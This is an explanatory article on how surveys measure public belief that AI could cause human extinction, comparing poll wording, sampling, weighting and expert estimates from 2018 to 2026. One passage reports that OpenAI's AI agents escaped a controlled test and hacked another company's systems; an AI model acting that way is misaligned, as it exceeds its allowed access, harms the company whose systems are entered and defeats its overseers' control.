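# Public belief in a chance of human extinction from AI, and how people weigh it against other catastrophes

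## What the surveys ask and how they are made

Since the spring of 2023, pollsters have asked people whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, how likely that is, how much it worries them, and how AI compares as a threat with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

Published figures that look contradictory can both be right, because respondents answered different questions. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that 4% of American adults saw AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Eight days after that report came out, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

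### How the question reached the pollsters

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an early survey of 2,000 American adults, which the polling firm YouGov ran in June 2018. Extinction appeared only in the most negative answer on a scale, and 12% chose that answer, expecting that machines able to outdo the median human at almost all economically relevant work would be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Respondents also rated the likelihood and impact of fifteen global risks over the next ten years, and put AI low on both.

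In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults more bluntly how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in some AI development. Critics complained that earlier questions in the poll had primed people, so YouGov reordered the questions, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens that same month.

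On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published the one-sentence CAIS statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

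Polling had already begun when the statement appeared, but it gave pollsters a sentence they could put to the public word for word. Rethink Priorities asked about it on 2 and 3 June, and estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with it. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can agree with it, because they think even a small chance of losing everybody deserves the attention governments give to pandemics. People can also reject it despite thinking extinction likely, if they believe that nobody can do anything about it.

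### Possible, probable, worrying, most likely

Headlines about AI and extinction tend to run together four things that a survey can measure separately.

Anyone who doesn't rule out extinction from AI thinks it is *possible*. YouGov's second poll offered "impossible" as an answer, and one in ten Americans chose it. The other nine in ten may include people who would put the chance at one in a million, so we learn more by asking about *probability*. Some pollsters ask for a number, as a percentage or as odds. Others offer a verbal scale, with answers such as "somewhat likely", and leave each respondent to decide what the words mean.

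*Concern* is harder to interpret. Elsey and Moss point out that a respondent who ticks "very concerned" might mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, that she feels anxious about it, or some mixture. Answers about concern can also differ widely from answers about likelihood. In YouGov's results, 62% of Americans called an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about one.

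*Ranking* AI against other dangers shows their order but not how likely people think each one is. Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction this century at 5% from AI and 10% from nuclear war. If a pollster asks for the single most likely cause, she names nuclear war, as would a man who thinks AI is harmless. She may be very concerned about AI because extinction is the worst thing she can imagine, or barely concerned because she rarely thinks about it. Journalists could therefore honestly count her either among the people who believe in the danger or among those who don't.

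### Extinction and milder disasters

Pollsters also describe different disasters. YouGov's "end of the human race on Earth" is close to the strict meaning of extinction. "Destroying humanity" is looser, because some respondents will picture everyone dying and others the ruin of civilisation, with survivors. "Threatening human survival" is weaker, since a threat may never be realised, and someone who thinks the chance is 2% can consistently say yes. The 61% who told a pollster that AI threatens humanity's future could have been thinking of permanent dictatorship or mass unemployment.

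Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they have built. In some accounts this leads to extinction, but people could also lose control and survive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, lists catastrophic damage, loss of control and human extinction as separate risks.

The 2018 survey shows how much the description of a risk matters. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, which reproduces Zhang and Dafoe's questionnaire, defines the AI item among the fifteen global risks as consequences causing "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment", which might include a bad recession. Another item concerned failures of critical AI systems that could kill 10% or more of all humans. That would be the worst disaster in history, but with eight billion people alive, it could still leave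 more than seven billion. Even the 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" need not have expected extinction, because the word "possibly" meant the option also covered very bad outcomes short of it.

### Deadlines and thresholds

A probability of extinction means little without a time period. If a danger has a steady 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any given year, the chance that it does so is about 1% within ten years, 9.5% within a hundred and 63% within a thousand. Someone with this one belief should therefore call extinction very unlikely, fairly unlikely or more likely than not, depending on the period.

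Pollsters have asked about extinction over very different periods. YouGov asked about the end of humanity from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and the share calling it at least somewhat likely rose from 18% for the next decade to 51% for the next millennium. Its question about AI had no time limit. Elsey and Moss saw that respondents might have been thinking of the very distant future, so they asked about the next 10 and the next 50 years. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities switched to "by the year 2100".

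The length of the period may also explain why AI ranked low among the fifteen risks in the 2018 survey. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that Americans either did not regard AI as a substantial global risk, or did but expected the harm to come after the ten years were up. The second explanation fits the answers to another question. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that a third of respondents expected harm when asked to suppose that such machines could arrive "one day" and to judge their long-run effect on humanity. But this explanation requires respondents to have imagined a delay between the machines' arrival and the harm, since the median respondent gave a 54% chance that the machines would exist within ten years.

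The phrase "non-trivial chance" is also ambiguous. It means a probability above zero and high enough to matter, but people disagree about where that begins. Suppose ten respondents put the chance of extinction at 0, 0, 0.1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Eight of them see some chance, seven see a chance of at least 1%, and three see a chance of at least 10%. Their mean answer is 8.9%, and their median, the midpoint of the ordered answers, is 1.5%. A headline writer could choose any of these figures, and one person's answer accounts for more than half of the mean. A claim about a non-trivial chance therefore needs a stated threshold, such as any chance above zero, at least 1% or at least 10%. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution of answers for much the same reason.

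### Who answers

Surveys recruit people in two basic ways. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a frame that covers all or almost all of the population, such as a list of every residential address (American Association for Public Opinion Research [AAPOR], 2022). For an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often through an online panel that pays them a little for each questionnaire. YouGov's April 2023 respondents came from its opt-in panel. Elsey and Moss recruited theirs on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They paid £0.75 for about five minutes and advertised only "A survey about current attitudes", to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with a special interest in AI.

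*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, compares answers to the same questionnaire from three samples of each kind, 29,937 adults in all, with 28 figures from high-quality government sources. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30 the opt-in error was 11.2 points, which matters here because YouGov found young adults twice as likely as the over-65s to be concerned about AI ending humanity.

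Much of the error seems to come from people who answer without reading the questions. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered "Yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 to 2% in the probability panels. A finding that 5% of people hold a startling belief is therefore weak evidence if it comes from an opt-in sample without attention checks. Elsey and Moss included two attention checks and kept 2,444 of 2,523 respondents after all exclusions.

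Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random selection is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for a firm that conducts both probability and opt-in surveys, so they have an interest in the answer, but Pew's own data give their argument some support. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within 3 points.

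### From respondents to the population

Survey volunteers are rarely representative of the country, so pollsters weight their answers, counting those from under-represented groups more and those from over-represented groups less. For example, if half of a country's adults are under 50 but 70 of 100 respondents are, pollsters count each answer from someone under 50 less and each answer from someone 50 or older more.

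| Group | Respondents | Number they should be | Weight | Say extinction is likely | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 70 | 50 | 50/70 = 0.71 | 28 | 20 |
| 50 and over | 30 | 50 | 50/30 = 1.67 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 100 | | 34 | 30 |

The raw result is 34% and the weighted result is 30%. Real surveys have to balance several features at once. The most common method is raking. As the Pew Research Center describes it, the pollster adjusts the weights until the sexes are in proportion, then does the same for education. If that upsets the balance of the sexes, the pollster adjusts for sex again, and repeats these steps until all the features are in proportion. In matching, the pollster instead draws up a model sample that resembles the population and keeps the most similar volunteer for each person in it. For the 2018 survey, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched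 them down to 2,000, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*.

Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method, multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), which addresses the problem that groups become tiny once features are combined. Fifty states and the District of Columbia, two sexes, five age brackets and five levels of education already make 2,550 combinations, more than Elsey and Moss had respondents, and they also wanted to allow for race, income and party. The analyst first fits a statistical model to the whole sample to estimate how the answer varies with each feature. The "multilevel" part pulls the estimates for thinly populated groups towards the general pattern, so that three unusual respondents in Wyoming do not determine the estimate for the state. The analyst then uses the model to predict the answer in every combination, including those in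 which nobody took the survey, and averages the predictions, weighting each by the number of adults in that combination according to census data. The national estimate is therefore the sum of all the N × p divided by the sum of all the N, where N is the number of adults in a combination and p is the predicted share who give the answer.

All these methods assume that the volunteers in a group think like the people in that group who never volunteered. In the table above, the thirty older respondents stand in for every older adult in the country, and if they are unusual (more at home online, say), weighting them up magnifies the error. When the Pew Research Center tested the methods on large opt-in surveys, weighting by demographics alone cut the average bias only from 8.4 points to 7.6. Adding political variables brought it down to 6 at best. Elsey and Moss reweighted their sample for how often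 people use the internet, one likely source of bias, and the results barely changed. No online poll can reach the about 7% of American adults who never go online, though a group that small would have to hold very different views to change a national figure much.

### What the margin of error leaves out

*How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) defines the margin of error as the range within which the true answer probably falls. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 respondents and a result of 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way.

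The formula covers only the error that comes from random sampling. The Pew Research Center considers three other sources of error just as important: people who decline to take part, people the pollster had no way to reach, and questions that fail to measure what they should. It estimates that the real margin is often about double the reported one. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* reaches the same figure from 10,443 American election polls. About 23% of those polls missed the result by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" that covers every source of error.

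The formula for a margin of sampling error assumes random selection, so its use with opt-in samples is doubtful. Langer (2026) quotes AAPOR's judgement that reporting such a margin for an opt-in sample is "misleading". YouGov nonetheless gave one of about 3% for its April 2023 poll. Elsey and Moss derived a separate interval for each estimate from their model, so the accuracy of those intervals depends on the model.

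A survey about extinction can't be checked against a count of what people really believe, the way an election poll can be checked against the vote, so bad measurement can go unnoticed. Zhang and Dafoe found one probable case in their own survey. Taken at face value, their respondents' answers implied that about eight of the fifteen global risks would occur within ten years, each doing significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. One explanation they give is that people drifted towards the middle of the answer scale, which was 40–60%, and they warn against taking the probabilities literally. Elsey and Moss caution that most respondents to their own poll had probably never considered the subject before, and that some may have made up an opinion on the spot.

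## Surveys that ask for a probability in numbers

Percentage answers let readers apply whatever threshold they choose, which answers such as "somewhat likely" do not. But few people have practice putting a number on something that has never happened. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults how likely, as a percentage, AI was to cause human extinction by 2100.

### The June 2023 poll

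The method was similar to that of the think tank's April poll. The researchers recruited 2,503 adults on Prolific, paid them £0.60 each for about four minutes, and analysed the answers of the 2,407 who finished and passed two attention checks. They then used multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered.

The estimated most common answer was about 1%, while the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. In a separate model, an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero, with an interval from 11.1% to 14.6%.

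The same set of answers can have a mode of 1%, a median of 15% and a mean of 26% when many answers are close to zero and the rest are spread far above it. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 90%. The mode, or most common answer, is 1%, the only answer given twice. The median is 15%, halfway between the fifth answer and the sixth. The answers add up to 262, so the mean is 26.2%. Nobody in the group answered 15% or 26%. The three highest answers account for 195 of the 262 points. If the highest answer were 50% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 22.2%, but the median and the mode would not change.

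Rethink Priorities itself warns that the mean may mislead, but that figure isn't just the result of a few extreme answers.

 

A sizeable minority of the public must have given very high numbers for the overall mean to reach 26%. The lower half gave answers from 0 to 15%, and about a quarter of that half said zero, so its average can't be much above 11%. The upper half must therefore average at least 41%. If everyone else in the upper half had said exactly 15%, about 15 in every 100 adults would have had to say 100%.

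Rethink Priorities cautions that respondents who answer in probabilities may not understand what the numbers imply. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people in their 2018 survey tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale. Some who wrote 50% in June 2023 may likewise have meant that they had no idea.

People who answer 15% may mean "probably not". Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict events, gives an example in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A New York Times podcast had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15%. That was also the median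 answer in the June 2023 poll. Like Khan, many respondents who answered near the median may have thought they were reporting a small risk.

### How many people see a non-trivial chance

If 13% of adults say zero, about 87% put the chance above zero, which is the loosest threshold.

The median answer was 15%, so about half of adults put the chance at 15% or more, and at least half put it at 10% or more. The share who put it at 1% or more is between that half and the 87% who gave an answer above zero. It is about 87% if everyone answered in whole numbers, and lower if some people gave answers such as 0.1% or 0.5%.

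Answering in whole numbers causes a further difficulty. A respondent who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 must say either 0%, denying any risk, or 1%, overstating her belief a hundredfold. Katja Grace, who leads a series of surveys of AI researchers, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that many answers of 0% and 1% in her own data may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean, but it can greatly change the share above a threshold. If the two people who said 1% in the invented group really meant 0.01%, the median stays at 15% and the mean falls only from 26.2% to 26.0%, but the share at 1% or more falls from nine in ten to seven in ten.

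This problem is less serious for the finding that about half of adults chose 15% or more, because nobody rounds one in a million up to 15%. But as Khan's answer suggests, people may use 15% loosely for anything they consider unlikely.

The April poll gives another reason to think that people use numbers loosely. It offered answers in words, and Rethink Priorities estimated from it that 66% of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". Seven weeks later, when the June question asked for a number, only 13% answered zero. The June question also allowed more time for extinction to happen, which should raise the answers somewhat. But unless opinion shifted enormously in those weeks, many Americans would call extinction "not at all likely" and also give it a probability above zero.

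### Other figures from the public

The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to several hundred people recruited on Prolific. According to 80,000 Hours, their median was a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The June 2023 poll also used Prolific and asked for a percentage chance of extinction from AI by the same date, but its median was more than seven times as high.

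Several differences between the surveys could account for this. The institute's respondents were college graduates, whereas Rethink Priorities estimated the answer for all adults. The institute also asked about extinction from all causes together, and someone who puts the total at 5% can't consistently put AI alone at 15%. Rethink Priorities showed its respondents the CAIS statement, which may have raised their estimates if they read it before answering. Neither survey was designed to separate these effects, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

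In both surveys, at least half the respondents put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% or higher. The surveys differ at 10%, a chance that at least half of Americans would meet or exceed on Rethink Priorities' estimate, but at most half of the institute's respondents did. The agreement at 1% also depends on asking for a plain percentage. When the institute showed people the odds of some rare events and asked again, their median answer fell from 2% to one in 30 million.

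People who had chosen to attend an event on the subject gave a much higher figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, and that the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The question covered "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and respondents picked a band instead of writing a number. The paper attributes much of the gap between this audience and AI researchers to self-selection, so the result is very weak evidence of what the public believes.

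The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent numbers from the public, but for a much smaller disaster. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the public's answer as 35%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments).

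The 35% figure for a disaster that kills at least 50 people looks surprisingly low next to the June 2023 poll's 15% for extinction. Anything that kills everyone also kills at least 50 people, and one would expect the smaller disaster to be many times more likely, but 35% is little more than twice 15%. The later deadline in the extinction question explains part of this, and the two surveys drew on different people. Respondents may also have given something like 15% or 35% for any bad event that seemed possible but not very likely, without scaling their answers to the size of the disaster.

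The public's high estimates of extinction risk don't seem to come from expecting more powerful AI than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median member of the public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2037, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2028 for the median superforecaster. But only 42.0% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

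The June 2023 poll is still valuable because a large sample of Americans answered a question about extinction itself by a given date. But it took place in the week when the CAIS statement was in the news, and it is now more than three years old, so it doesn't show what people would say in 2026.

### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Rethink Priorities compared the public's answers with those of well-known people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill 3%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone, more than 90%. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public was not obviously out of step with people concerned about AI risk, but these estimates vary so widely that few answers would be.

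Surveys of researchers offer a better comparison. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest one to that point in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 to take part. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded. The results are now a historical record, since the respondents answered less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

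Each researcher received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

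The researchers' answers are skewed like the public's, with a long tail of high estimates that pulls the mean well above the median. Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, which is fairly similar to the American public, at least half of whom did so. The medians differ more, at 5% or 10% for researchers and 15% for the public.

The gap on extinction alone may be wider than these answers suggest. The researchers' questions also covered permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their say over the future, and two of the three had no deadline. Rethink Priorities asked only about extinction, and only up to 2100. The same person should give a higher answer to a broader question with more time, yet the researchers' answers were lower. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts document that nobody knows how much of the researchers'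 probability belongs to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. For example, some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

The only survey here that asked the public and experts the same question found almost no gap between them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, according to 80,000 Hours, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% after months in which they could read and answer one another's arguments. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The public's 2% was between the estimates of the two groups. Whether the public is more pessimistic than experts therefore depends on which survey and which experts are used for the comparison.

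The researchers' median estimate was 10% for extinction through a loss of control over AI, but 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. The broader danger includes the narrower one, so it can't be less likely. No individual gave inconsistent answers, because nobody saw both questions, but as a group the researchers gave more weight to a danger when the question described how it might come about.

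Researchers' estimates of the danger also didn't follow their forecasts of progress. In the 2022 survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, they gave the same odds for 2047. Their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% and 10% on the two questions that Grace and colleagues asked in both years. Perhaps researchers think the danger doesn't depend on when such machines arrive. Or perhaps they answer 5% to express a general unease, which new information about dates does little to change.

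### Criticism of the researcher survey

In early January 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American collected objections from people invited to take the survey behind that figure, and asked Grace about some of the objections.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and pointed out that some told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will one day exist. Not every researcher accepts that. The objection applies directly to one question, which asked about the long-run effects of such machines and gave "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The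 median probability given for such outcomes was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The three questions in the table don't include the assumption, and their medians were as high or higher, so the headline figure doesn't directly depend on it. However, respondents had met the assumption earlier in the questionnaire, and it could still have influenced their answers.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it matters whether researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should find out. Both points seem right to me. A question that doesn't specify how extinction would happen can establish that researchers are uneasy, but two people who answer 5% may have quite different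 events in mind. The same is true of the public polls.

Other critics doubted that the respondents were typical. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that it attracted junior people and those keen to be heard. This worry is reasonable, since 85% of the people contacted didn't take part. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure. But this check doesn't show what the people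 who ignored the invitation, or researchers from the ethics conferences that were left out, would have said.

Some critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do as much good as possible and has come to treat AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money was spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The team also published the wording of the questions, so readers can judge it for themselves.

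Dietterich's broadest complaint was that most respondents were probably not analyzing the risk carefully. Grace and colleagues largely agree, saying that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting and that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how dangerous AI is, but it matters less for a comparison of beliefs, because a hasty guess can still be what somebody believes.

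### Newer estimates from experts

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures from its expert panel, though for a catastrophe short of extinction. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. It asked for one answer if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks.

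| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so an expert who answers consistently can't rate extinction as more likely than a catastrophe of this kind. The median expert estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 should therefore be at most 2% if progress is slow and at most 10% if it is rapid. Both limits are below the 15% that the median American gave for extinction in June 2023.

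## Polls that offer words instead of numbers, 2023 to 2026

Most pollsters offer a verbal scale instead of asking for a percentage, then publish the share of people who chose the stronger answers. Almost anyone can answer such a question, including people who would find it absurd to write down 3% or 15%. But pollsters word their scales differently and make their own choices about which answers to combine for the headline figure, so two polls can report very different shares even when opinion hasn't changed.

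### The next 10 years and the next 50

In mid-April 2023 (its report gives both the 14th and the 21st), before it asked for percentages in June, Rethink Priorities asked American adults to choose a worded answer for how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next 10 years and within the next 50. From the 2,444 responses it analysed, it estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction at least "moderately likely" within 10 years and 22% within 50. For both periods, most people chose "not at all likely" or "slightly likely", and "not at all likely" was the most common answer. Older respondents were less inclined than younger ones to think extinction at all likely.

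The 66% of adults in this poll who called extinction "not at all likely" were probably answering about the next 10 years. For that period, 91% chose one of the two lowest answers, so 25% would have chosen "slightly likely" and 9% something higher, which is plausible. For the 50-year period, only 78% chose one of the two lowest answers. If 66% had chosen "not at all likely", only 12% would have chosen "slightly likely" and 22% something higher, which would be an odd dip in the middle.

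If the 66% does refer to a 10-year period, it conflicts less with the June poll, in which only 13% put the chance of extinction at zero, because the June question ran to 2100, 67 years later. Some people may still call a chance of 1 or 2% "not at all likely", but the two polls are weaker evidence of that than they first appear.

Rethink Priorities also tried to find out whether people were misreporting their views. Respondents might hide a belief that AI will kill everyone to avoid seeming unhinged, or claim to be worried to avoid seeming naive. People have less reason to misreport what they think others believe, so the researchers asked respondents to guess what share of American adults thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% estimated from people's own answers. A few people could have been hiding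 their belief, or people could overestimate how worried others are, and the researchers say they can't tell which from their data. Even if the average guess was right, fewer than one in five adults held the belief in April 2023.

In a YouGov poll the same month, 17% of Americans called it "very likely" that AI would end humanity and 27% called it "somewhat likely". The total, 44%, is twice Rethink Priorities' estimate for the next 50 years. YouGov set no time limit, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of words probably mattered too. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" to people who saw a small chance of extinction, and some of them might have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll.

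### Two polls before the summer of 2026

In October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely several futures were. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, 53% called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", a statement with no deadline.

Answers to two other statements in the poll make that 53% harder to interpret. While 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares total 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. They weren't necessarily confused, since they may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "I could see that happening", which someone can say of two futures that exclude each other. If so, many of the 53% meant only that they could see AI destroying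 humanity, not that they expected it.

A poll for the online magazine The Argument produced a figure half as high. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and Jain, in *NEW POLL*, reports that 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults, and it asked about extinction, which is a stricter idea than destroying humanity, so the lower figure doesn't show that fear halved in the seven months between the polls. Gaps this large are a reason to be wary of any trend pieced together from different pollsters' questions.

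### Incidents and warnings, July to September 2026

Most of the recent polls came after a summer in which OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, put the chance of that within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

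In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But pollsters that autumn didn't question the same people before and after these events, so their results can't show how many people changed their minds because of them.

### The polls of September and October 2026

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk, 26% a moderate one and 15% a very small one, while 7% saw no risk. The remaining 15% chose none of these answers.

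The headline figure was 63%, the sum of the three strongest answers. Adding those who saw a very small risk brings it to 78%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 87% of adults who gave a chance above zero in June 2023, because the June question covered only the period up to 2100. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, is that AI could destroy humanity "one day". Someone who thinks the danger will arise only in 2500 would count in the 78% but should have answered zero in June 2023. The 78% is also low partly because many people gave no rating. Among those who did, about 92% saw at least a very small risk.

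The 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain are harder to explain. Taken literally, their answers mean that one American adult in six expects AI to destroy humanity. Some may have been exaggerating to express alarm, and others may have clicked without reading, as Pew found that a minority do in opt-in polls. But Public First was not alone in finding people who say they consider the danger overwhelming. The June 2023 poll, which asked for percentages, could not have produced a mean of 26% without a sizeable minority of very high answers.

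Politico then published results from Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany alongside the American ones. Digi24, a Romanian news outlet, reports that more than half of adults in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The share was close to two thirds in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Canada. Small differences between the countries mean little, because translations of "moderate" may sound stronger or weaker than the English word. The broad similarity is more informative, since Americans were no more alarmed than the French or the Canadians even though the companies and the public quarrel were mostly American.

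Quinnipiac University's long-standing American poll produced the highest figure, published on 30 September. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% in the headline combines the first two groups. The words "could" and "potentially" make it even easier to express concern than a plain question about a threat to survival would.

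*Will AI harm humans?* reports on a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though more worry about people misusing the models. This is evidence that the public takes loss of control seriously, but harm is a broader fear than extinction, so the poll is little evidence of what people believe about extinction.

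The last of these American polls has the best documented sample. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October through Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, which recruits its members at random. According to ABC's account, carried in The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. The pollsters asked only half the sample some questions, which raises the margin of error for those questions from 2 points to 2.8, still small compared with the differences between these polls.

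Respondents to the ABC poll also rated several milder dangers from AI. For instance, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of greater economic inequality. Extinction came last, as one would expect if people were distinguishing between outcomes and not ticking "high risk" for everything, but a third of adults still saw a high risk of it.

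### Why 33%, 63% and 73% can all be right

Polls that ask different questions can get different results even when people's views stay the same and their answers are consistent. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 33 think the risk that AI will end humanity is high, 30 think it is moderate, 10 think it is very small but are still concerned, and 27 are not concerned. If ABC asked who sees a high risk, 33 would say yes. If Politico asked who sees at least a moderate risk, 63 would, and if Quinnipiac asked who is concerned, 73 would.

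Real respondents are less tidy, but their strongest answers suggest that something like this was going on.

| Poll | Headline figure | Answers included in it | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 73% | Very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico | 63% | Almost certain, significant or moderate risk | 37% almost certain or significant risk |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 33% | High risk | 33% high risk |

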